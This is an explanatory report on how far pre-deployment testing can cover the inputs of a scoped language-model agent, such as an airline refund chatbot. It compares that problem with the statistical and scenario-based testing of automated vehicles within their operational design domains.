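# Whether pre-deployment testing can cover the input space of a scoped language-model deployment

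## What a scoped deployment is and what it would mean to cover its inputs

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies usually adapt a general-purpose model to a job rather than build one for it. They write instructions for the job, connect software that the model can call (its tools), and open the result to customers or staff. A scoped deployment is a general-purpose language model put to one declared task with a fixed system prompt, tool set and user group. The system prompt is the set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

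Before launch, the company tests the deployment, hoping to show that it is fit to release. Engineers of automated vehicles have faced a similar problem for longer. They cannot test a car on everything that could happen on a road, so they specify the conditions in which it will drive and test it under those conditions.

### Operational design domains and scoped deployments

The declared conditions are usually called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) gives the standard definition, which is the set of operating conditions in which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". The conditions can include geography, weather, time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. Its examples include a truck that picks up parts inside a sea port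 with a mapped boundary and takes them by a specified route to a distribution center 30 miles away, in daytime only.

In the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the conditions of its ODD, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by itself or by returning control to a human driver. SAE International calls such a state a minimal risk condition, for example a car parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. A developer who cannot adequately show that the vehicle does these things may have to narrow the conditions.

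Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the operational design domain (ODD) to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risks, so assessors should take each intended use separately. Aviation regulators already do this. They certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. In driving terms, an all-purpose chatbot resembles a level 5 vehicle, whose ODD is unlimited according to the international standard *Specification for operational design domain*. A scoped deployment is an attempt to return to level 4, where the system works unaided but only inside stated limits.

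The analogy holds up well enough to be useful, but the two kinds of limit do different work.

| | Operational design domain | Scoped deployment |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer declares | Roads, area, weather, speed, time of day | Task, system prompt, tools, user group |
| What arrives from outside | Sensor readings of a physical scene | Any text a user types, plus documents and tool results |
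| How the system detects an exit | Largely by map, clock and sensors | Largely by the model's own reading of the text |
| What should follow an exit | A minimal risk condition, or a human driver | A refusal, or handover to a person |
| What the system can do beyond the job | Little | Whatever the general model can do with the tools it has |

An operational design domain (ODD) mostly describes the world around the vehicle, whereas the scope of a language-model deployment mostly describes the system itself. The *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) distinguishes the operating environment, which is what evaluators assume about the setting, from the operational envelope, which is the range of behavior they declare acceptable. Proposals for agents (models that act through tools) focus more on the envelope. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI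 Agents* (2026), the envelope includes the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, safety properties that must always hold, and regulatory constraints. All of these describe the agent, and none limits what can be typed into the chat window.

It is also harder to detect when a language-model deployment has gone outside its scope. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, lists among the purposes of an ODD helping developers work out which sensors or data they need to tell whether the system is inside its expected conditions. For the truck at the sea port, a clock and a map position provide much of that information. No comparable instrument can distinguish a refund request from a request for legal advice that mentions a refund, so the model under test has to make that distinction.

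### The refund agent and its inputs

One example of a scoped deployment is a chat agent that handles refunds on an airline's website. The system prompt describes the job and the tone, and the airline loads its refund-policy documents into a searchable store. The agent has tools to look up a booking, search the refund policy, issue a refund of up to $500, and hand the conversation to a person. It holds one million conversations a month. The airline has defined three failures: a refund that the policy does not allow, the disclosure of another customer's data, and a false statement of the policy.

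The refund agent is invented, but public benchmarks include similar agents. *τ-bench* (2024), a test suite for customer-service agents, includes an airline agent that books, changes, cancels and refunds flights. The version in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has 12 tools and a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The airline rules, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), allow a customer to cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking and state that the booking software does not check whether the agent follows the rules. We assume that the refund agent's tool likewise enforces only the $500 limit and leaves the rest of the policy to the model, so a wrongful refund of $300 goes through if the model requests it.

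The airline's list of failures reflects a choice about what to count. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists slightly different failures for customer service, namely incorrect information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misread intentions. An agent that transfers every customer to a person would commit none of the airline's three failures, but it would be useless.

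Suppose two customers each type "Can I get my money back for tomorrow's flight?" The answer is yes for the first, who booked this morning, and no for the second, who booked in March on a non-refundable fare. The model can tell them apart only by the booking record, which it sees after it calls a tool. The input is therefore everything the model reads before it acts: the system prompt, the customer's text, the conversation so far, the policy passages that the search returned, and the tool results. The airline wrote some of this, the customer wrote some, and a third party may have written some too, such as a travel agent who left a remark on the booking.

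The airline can therefore change the inputs even if customers behave the same way. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, the agent receives the whole airline policy as its system prompt, so editing one clause changes the input to every later conversation. The input space, the set of all inputs the deployed system could receive, is therefore large. It includes every refund request in every wording with every booking behind it, as well as the poems, threats, pasted emails and baggage questions that people will send to any open text box.

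### What one test consists of

A test case is an input, or a scripted situation that produces one, and a criterion for success. A test oracle is the rule, person or model that decides whether the test passed. The failure rate is the probability that a conversation in real use ends in a defined failure. At a million conversations a month, a rate of one in 10,000 means about 100 failures a month.

The sample refund test in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* combines several oracles. Code checks that the database shows a processed refund, the agent verified the customer's identity, the amount was no more than $100 and the conversation took at most ten turns. A second language model then judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. For the refund agent, code can catch most wrongful refunds by comparing the payment with the booking and the rules.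 Detecting a false statement of policy takes a human or model reader, and readers disagree. Oracles can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in the policy of a τ²-bench flight-booking task and reached a better result for the user, which the test as written scored as a failure.

The same input can also produce different outputs. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs can differ at an early word and end in different actions. A passed test therefore shows only one of the possible outcomes for that input. For example, Anthropic notes that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

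### Three senses of "cover"

When someone says that the tests covered the inputs, they may mean that the testers tried every input, that they tried inputs from every class in a stated classification, or that they sampled enough inputs from real use to put an upper bound on the failure rate. Software engineers call these exhaustive testing, partition testing and operational testing.

Exhaustive testing is sometimes possible. If the airline handled refunds through a web form with five menus, a tester could try every combination in an afternoon. There would be 108 of them: cabin (three options), reason for cancelling (three), booked within the last 24 hours or not, membership tier (three), and insured or not. With a chat window, customers could express each combination in an unlimited number of ways. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10^80 different strings of 20 words. Even if only one in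 10^50 made sense, 10^30 messages would remain, not counting differences in bookings or earlier turns. Testing each of the 108 combinations once would not be exhaustive for a language model either, because its outputs vary for the same input.

The same limit applies to driving. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing systems such as obstacle detection for automatic trains, Wiesbrock (2026) assumes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. Whatever success testing has had in driving rests on the other two senses of coverage.

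**Partition testing** divides the input space into classes and tries at least one input from each. For the refund agent, the 108 combinations could serve as the classes, with one conversation written for each. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) instead derives the classes from a graph of which agents may call which tools, then uses a language model to write a conversation that exercises each part of the graph. The simplest criterion based on such a graph requires every permitted tool to be called once, and four conversations would meet it for the refund agent. Full coverage could therefore mean 4 tests or 108, so a coverage figure is meaningful only if the division it is based on is also given.

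Generalizing from one tested input to its whole class requires an assumption, which Wiesbrock states as a uniformity hypothesis. Testers should keep dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be equal across all samples from a class. He concedes that, with realistic capacities, hardly anyone can do this systematically. The assumption looks even weaker for free text, because a one-line request and a six-paragraph complaint with an airline employee's email pasted into it can fall in the same class, out of 108, and there is little reason to expect the agent to fail equally often on both.

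Existing test suites suggest that developers struggle to test open-ended values. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) studies the ordinary code around an agent, focusing on branches where the path taken depends on the model's output. Developers' tests fully covered 50% of the branches that act as policy guards (15 of 30), but only 17.71% of those that depend on generated content. These figures are for code, which is smaller and better understood than the model's input space.

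**Operational testing** draws its cases from the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs in real use. Pizza and Strigini contrast it with choosing cases because they seem likely to fail or satisfy a coverage criterion. Testing a sample of known size, drawn in the right proportions, lets testers put an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated level of confidence.

A model's measured accuracy depends on the proportions of different inputs in the test set. Wiesbrock illustrates this with an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester correctly measures 94% accuracy on 900 cats and 100 dogs, and another correctly measures 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. With dogs and cats in the ratio found in Germany, about 3 to 4, the accuracy is 90.7%.

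The same thing happens to the refund agent, with larger consequences. Suppose the testers run one conversation for each of the 108 classes, and the agent passes all but one, a class in which it always fails. The suite has covered its whole partition, and the agent scores 99%. The score would be the same whether the failing class made up 5% of real conversations, causing 50,000 failures a month, or one conversation in 100,000, causing ten.

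A suite can also have the opposite problem. If testers draw 3,000 conversations at random from real use, they get a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but the sample has about a 97% chance of missing a class of conversation that occurs once in 100,000. Whether this matters depends on the failure. Ten wrongful refunds of $200 a month would cost the airline $2,000, which it may well accept. It is less likely to accept ten disclosures a month of other people's travel plans.

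In *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) concluded from theoretical models of ordinary software that partition testing is more valuable when testers draw the classes narrowly around failures they expect. They also found that, as usually practiced, it has little value for gaining confidence from tests that passed. Much current testing of agents looks for expected failures in this way. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. This is sensible early in development, but testers cannot use those tasks to estimate a failure rate because they chose them for having failed. The 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench are likewise good for comparing models, but they are not a sample of any airline's traffic.

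Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, draw a harsher conclusion for safety-critical uses. They argue that empirical evaluation alone cannot provide the necessary assurance, because nobody can list the possible failures of a language-model agent at design time. That premise is hard to dispute, and it rules out exhaustive testing and weakens partition testing. Operational testing is less affected because it doesn't need such a list. It needs inputs that resemble real use and an oracle that recognizes failures when they occur. Their argument still applies to harms that the airline never thought to define, because no oracle checks for them.

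The question for a company about to launch an agent is therefore which of these senses of coverage it can achieve before launch, for which failures, and for how long. An airline might reasonably hope to bound the rate of common wrongful refunds by sampling. Doing the same for rare disclosures is harder, especially if a hostile customer is trying to cause one. Whatever the airline establishes, it establishes only for the model version, system prompt and policy documents it tested.

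## How testing inside a driving domain yields statistical evidence

Operational testing of automated vehicles is, roughly, sampling from a population of driving. The operational design domain (ODD) defines that population, which might be every mile a robotaxi service will cover on the surface streets of Phoenix. The developer drives a sample of those miles, in proportion to expected passenger demand, and counts the failures. The resulting limit on the failure rate applies to the whole population, including streets and situations that the test cars never encountered. The developer assumes that the cars will do as well next year as they did in the sample.

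The operational profile comes from software reliability engineering, where John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, popularized it in the early 1990s.

### The zero-failure bound

The simplest case is a test with no failures at all. Suppose that every mile carries the same probability p of a failure and that the miles are independent. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. It shrinks as p grows, so a long clean record makes high values of p hard to believe. By convention, testers rule out any p that would have produced the clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves

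(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 miles without a failure, the tester can claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about one per 1,000 miles. The same arithmetic works with conversations in place of miles.

The 95% means that a tester who follows this rule will set the limit too low in at most one test in 20. It does not mean that this car has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test. If failures occur, the limit rises to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two.

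### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. One death along the way would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles.

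A lower confidence level requires fewer miles. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components, and at that level about 64 million miles would be enough. However, a fleet with the same fatality rate as human drivers would then pass half the time.

Most of the interesting questions need far more driving than this. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of testing. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of detecting the improvement and about 11 billion for an 80% chance. The table gives the distances for each kind of failure.

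| What the developer wants to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

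For comparison, Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries before release. Testing is more practical for the more common failures in the first row, since driving a few million miles without one is feasible. Whether the method works therefore depends largely on how rare the failure is.

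### What the bound assumes

The 95% confidence level accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. It doesn't account for the possibility that one of the method's assumptions is false, and testers usually can't detect a false assumption from the number of failures.

The sample has to represent the driving the claim covers. Failure-free driving on Sunday mornings does not bound the failure rate on wet Friday nights. Human crash rates also vary substantially from place to place, so Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

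All n miles must also be driven with one version of the software, yet no developer would freeze its software for the 12.5 years in Kalra and Paddock's example. Strictly speaking, if engineers fix a failure, the count restarts from zero. Developers who carry the old miles forward are assuming that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is what they want to test.

Testers must be able to recognize failures. Airbag deployments are easy to count, but failures are harder to identify when a safety driver takes over before anything happens, because engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done. The human crash data used for comparison is also incomplete. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that police receive no report of 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage.

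It is less obvious that the miles are independent. A hundred cars that spend one dry month in one city cover many miles but sample only one month's weather. If flooded roads cause most of the failures, the number of separate storms matters more than the number of miles, and the formula will give too low a limit on the failure rate.

Finally, the environment has to stay the same, but roads close for construction and other drivers change how they behave. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that the benchmark changes too, since the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

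### Why developers do not rely on miles alone

Simulation removes the danger and much of the cost of driving, but accidents are just as rare in a faithful simulation as they are on the road. A tester who draws situations at random needs about 100 million runs to estimate a probability of one in a million to within about 10%.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, showed one way around this. They start from a base distribution, a statistical model of ordinary traffic learned from recordings of human drivers, which serves as the operational profile. The simulator draws situations from this model and scores each run on a continuous measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision. The goal is to estimate the probability that the score falls below a chosen threshold.

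At each stage, the method runs a batch of simulations, discards the safest, and replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones. It then varies the copies at random, in steps that respect the probabilities in the traffic model. Each batch is more dangerous than the last, and the process repeats until the runs reach the threshold. The method records the fraction of runs that get past the current level at each stage, and the product of these fractions estimates the probability of the dangerous event. If one run in ten gets past the level at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million, even though no stage required observing an event rarer than one in ten. Importance sampling is the general technique of sampling rare events more often than they occur and then correcting for it.

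Norden and colleagues tried the method on OpenPilot, a highway driver-assistance system from the company Comma AI. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that random sampling would need. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the traffic model, and they call learning such a model a challenging open problem. If the model makes a certain kind of swerve ten times too rare, the estimated rate of accidents from that swerve will also be wrong. The method also needs a graded measure of danger, because it uses near misses to find crashes.

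Scenario tests put the car through chosen situations, in simulation or on a track. They are good for checking known hazards, but Norden and colleagues warn that developers who reuse a small set tend to overfit to it. In a variant based on real crashes, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other one. Scenario tests are of little use against hazards that nobody has imagined, which the automotive standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) treats as a separate class.

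Developers bring these pieces together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centers on such an argument. A robotaxi's safety case might include the claim that the car handles pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, supported by simulations, track tests and road miles. Waymo tests each new software version against acceptance criteria to decide whether to release it, then uses crash statistics to check whether that process works. A safety case can combine evidence that no formula can, but somebody has to judge, without a confidence interval, whether the argument is complete.

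### What driverless fleets have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crash rate with that of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and 0.29 crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 1.61. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports 0.01 compared with 0.21, a reduction of 95%.

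That last result is based on very few crashes. The published percentages imply three serious crashes where the human rate would predict 58. Waymo calculates 95% intervals with an exact method for counts, which for three crashes gives a range of about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. The top of that range is about 15% of the human rate. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report supports that classification, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If a few of the unknown cases were serious, Waymo's rate could double, but it would take dozens to reach the human rate.

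The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer intersection crashes with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, at 48% in Waymo's 2026 figures (88 crashes against an expected 169).

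This is Waymo's assessment of its own product, but outsiders can recompute it from public crash reports and Waymo's mileage files. It is strong evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers on the roads where the cars have driven. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo still has few freeway miles, and the cities have no appreciable snowfall. The figures also pool every software version. Splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, as Waymo argues, but a pooled average can hide one bad release.

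Waymo's total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but it does not settle their question about deaths. Their figure requires a run with no deaths, a single unchanged system and the national mix of roads. Waymo considers its mileage too small to detect a difference in fatal crashes and does not report them separately. It also accumulated these miles in commercial service, so it reached the distance that looked impossible in 2016 only after launch.

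### A fault that appeared in service

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behavior of other road users. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which reproduces Waymo's account, neither the prediction software nor the feature had caused this behavior before that release.

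Most of the fleet received the software in mid-September. Waymo detected the first known case through monitoring on September 22, and its engineers identified the cause in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an inquiry on October 17. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and later recalled the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

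A developer who counted only crashes would have recorded no problems that autumn. The fault violated two of the bound's assumptions, because the software had changed and the failure did not fit any category in the crash statistics. Waymo did not explain in its recall report why pre-release tests had missed the fault.

The fix did not end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. This time the failure came from the car and its human support together, so a test of the driving software alone would not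 have caught it.

NHTSA later opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

Two recalls in 2026 show how a developer can narrow its declared domain when the evidence turns out to be inadequate. Waymo found that on faster roads its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. NHTSA recorded that the company tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a remedy. Waymo also found that its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's notice shows that it restricted freeway driving, and NHTSA's chronology of the recall shows that it began to lift the restriction on June 25. In both cases Waymo stopped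 claiming competence in certain conditions and kept driving in the others, which works because a car can usually tell a freeway from a side street.

### What driving regulators require

In the United States, the regulator gets much of its evidence after launch. NHTSA requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes, including many minor ones that human drivers would never report to the police. It can then open an investigation, as it did over the school buses.

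On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, including rules on what a manufacturer must show before a vehicle goes on the road. UN News (2026) described the regulations as setting common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. The forum considered two drafts, a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, demonstrate that their test environments (including simulators) are credible, and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. After launch, manufacturers must monitor and report how the vehicles perform, and each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety data.

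According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the technical regulation, manufacturers must combine evidence from virtual, track and road tests and document a safety case. These requirements do not set a number of miles. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, when the drafts came before the forum in March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria.

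Reports differ on when the rules take effect, possibly because there are two instruments. WAM expected them to enter into force within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. China, which helped write the technical regulation, is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

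Before launch, a manufacturer with a large test fleet could drive enough road miles to compare its vehicles with the human-driver standard in the rules for ordinary injury crashes. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, it could not do the same for deaths, so it has to rely on simulation and argument at first and on monitoring once the vehicles are in service.

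## How coverage of free text can be measured

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^200 = 10^1000 possible messages of 200 tokens.

This count rules out exhaustive testing but shows little else. Road tests produce useful evidence even though the possible road scenes are uncountable, since a pedestrian can step out at any speed between one and two meters per second. The zero-failure bound does not depend on the size of the input space, so 3,000 conversations from real use without a failure support the same upper limit on the failure rate whether customers could send a million different messages or 10^1000.

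The size of the input space also matters less for partition testing, provided that there are few classes and the system behaves the same way within each one. A few hundred tests would be enough for the refund agent if it handled all requests about a given kind of booking in the same way, however customers worded them, but no practical number would be enough if a single word could change its decision.

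### How driving tests define their classes

Engineers who test automated vehicles in simulation usually start from a scenario, such as a truck merging from an on-ramp, and describe it with a few numbers, such as the truck's speed and the gap in front of it. They divide each number's range into bins and assume that one test represents every case in its combination of bins. Five numbers with four bins each give 1,024 combinations. Ten bins each would make the assumption safer but give 100,000 combinations. Developers can also attach criticality weights, so that a bin with a child near the curb adds more to the coverage score than a bin with an empty road. The score therefore depends on the weights they choose.

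*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process instead of bins. This statistical model estimates the result at an untested point from nearby tests, and is less certain further away from them. In the paper's simulations, the result was the shortest distance between the car and anything else, and the car failed if it came within one meter. Suppose the model predicts two meters at an untested point, with a standard deviation of half a meter. The chance that the true distance exceeds one meter is then about 98%, so a tester who requires 95% marks the point as safe. With a standard deviation of 1.5 meters, the chance falls to about 75%, and the tester marks the point as unknown. This divides the scenario into safe, unsafe and unknown regions, and the method chooses new tests where the model is uncertain or close to a boundary.

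The comparison of methods used ten scenarios with five parameters each and a limit of 1,000 tests per scenario. Coverage here means the share of the scenario space that a method labels as safe or unsafe.

| Method | Coverage | Share of failures it identified | Share of its "safe" verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test per bin | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Every pair of parameter values | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
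| Gaussian process | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

The three coverage figures are close together, but the Gaussian process identified more than twice as many of the failures. High coverage is therefore weak evidence even in driving, where the classes are comparatively easy to define. Applied Intuition, which sells simulation tools, conceded in its 2020 post *Using Domain Coverage to Measure an Automated Driving System’s Performance* that the industry had no accepted definition of coverage. It also pointed out that driving failures are not continuous, so good results at two neighboring points do not guarantee good results between them.

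### Lists of intents and topics

Testers list categories of input because text has no numeric dimension, such as speed or distance, to divide into bins. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) proposes semantic-category coverage, which requires tests to span the types of task, styles of language and levels of complexity that users might bring.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) uses a detailed scheme of this kind to test in-car assistants, including one from BMW, that recommend places to visit. Some features describe what the driver wants (type of venue, cuisine, price, rating, parking, payment). Others describe the style of the request, such as politeness and slang, or add disturbances, such as filler words and words that sound alike. The tester picks a value for each feature, and a language model writes a matching request, such as "Could you find me please an Italian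 bar, rated 4". The 13 features give 11,664,000 combinations.

For the refund agent, a list of intents might include refunds, policy questions, baggage, complaints and everything else. Full coverage of the list would show that the agent handled at least one conversation for each intent correctly once. It would not show how the agent handles other conversations with the same intent, or intents missing from the list. A message that asks for both a refund and a change to a companion's flight might fit two intents or neither.

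It can also be unclear which class a test belongs to. Code can read the cabin and the time of booking from the airline's database, but the reason for cancelling often appears only in the customer's message. "I can't face the trip after what happened to Mum" could mean a death, an illness or a change of mind. Generated messages can be invalid too. Two experts who reviewed 50 requests written for the navigation tests judged 93.5% of them valid on average, so a coverage report may count a few classes as covered when no test reached them.

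### Covering arrays

Combining several lists makes the number of classes grow quickly. Sorokin and colleagues give the example of eight features with at least five values each, which produce at least 5^8 = 390,625 combinations. At five seconds per test, testing each combination once takes more than 20 days.

Combinatorial testing tries to avoid this by assuming that only a few factors at a time cause a failure. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors appears at least once (or any three, or any four, for stronger arrays). Suppose the airline cares about three yes-or-no factors, which make eight combinations. Four tests cover every pair:

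| Test | Booked in the last 24 hours | Insured | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Polite |
| 2 | Yes | No | Angry |
| 3 | No | Yes | Angry |
| 4 | No | No | Polite |

In a table of pairwise tests, with one row per test and one column per two-valued factor, any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. The saving over testing every combination grows with the number of factors. Eight factors with five values each have 28 pairs of factors and 25 pairs of values for each, or 700 pairs in total. One test covers 28 of them, so full coverage takes at least 25 tests, and in practice a few dozen are enough. Covering every combination of values for every set of four factors takes at least 625 tests.

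According to *SeqTG* (2026), pairwise testing is particularly popular in industry, though finding the smallest array under realistic constraints is computationally hard. Testers rarely need the smallest array, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that generate arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

Full pairwise coverage means that every pair of values occurred together in some test. If a pair always causes a failure, one of the tests will trigger it. The tests can miss failures that need three factors because, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains, pairwise coverage leaves the remaining factors unconstrained. The four tests above never include an angry customer who booked long ago and has no insurance. That customer has the weakest claim to a refund and pushes hardest for one, but an agent that wrongly grants a refund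 only in this case would pass all four tests.

The guarantee also depends on how testers split the input into factors. *M³-Test* (2026) shows this with variants of the image and the wording, for models that answer questions about images. For the refund agent, testers could treat the 108 kinds of booking as one factor and 25 ways of writing as another, and 100% pairwise coverage would then require all 2,700 combinations. If they instead split the booking into its five original menus, and the writing into five tones and five levels of spelling, 25 tests would be enough for 100% pairwise coverage.

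In a follow-up study, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues measured how much such arrays help. They ran more than a million tests on five systems, comparing four-way combinatorial tests with random choices from the same features under the same two-hour limit. Both methods found about the same number of failures in the safety and navigation tests. For example, with GPT-5 behind the open-source navigation assistant, the combinatorial tests found 49 failures on average and the random tests found 56.

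The exception was an open-source assistant that controls windows, lights and heating, where the combinatorial tests found 61 failures with GPT-4o and random choice found 19. However, the combinatorial tests found fewer kinds of failure: when the researchers grouped similar failures into clusters, these tests reached only 28% of the clusters on average, compared with 54% for the random tests. On BMW's own car-control prototype, which had the same features, the combinatorial tests with GPT-4o found fewer failures than the random tests (232 against 281), so their advantage on the open-source assistant may owe more to that system than to the method.

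An evolutionary search, which recombines the features of the worst-scoring requests, found the most failures in most set-ups. Because the search favours requests that are likely to fail, its results are useful for repairing an agent but not for estimating how often the agent fails.

### Regions of embedding space

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. These numbers are somewhat like the coordinates of a driving scenario. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* proposes grouping them into clusters and checking that the tests reach each cluster. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a related method that divides a model's internal coordinates into regions of equal density and combines the regions using a covering array.

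Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025), in *AutoODD*, used embeddings to work out the operational design domain (ODD) of a model from its failures. A person first defines the categories of input and the possible keywords for each. A language model then works through a loop:

1. It picks one keyword from each category to make a description.
2. Software turns the description into an input, such as an image, and runs the model under test on it.
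3. A Gaussian process for each category records whether the model passed, using the embedding of the keyword as the coordinate.
4. In a fixed fraction of rounds (10% in the experiments), the Gaussian processes override the language model and choose the next test.

Martin and colleagues tried this on two image systems. One classified handwritten digits in ten colors, and the researchers had deliberately weakened it by leaving some of the 100 digit-color combinations out of its training data. The method found the failures quickly when a whole digit or color was missing, but did much worse when ten random combinations were missing, because they followed no pattern. The other system detects aircraft in camera images. Five categories, such as weather and background, gave 1,440 combinations, and the method found failures faster than random search did. When the language model could consult the Gaussian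 processes itself, without being overridden, it did worse.

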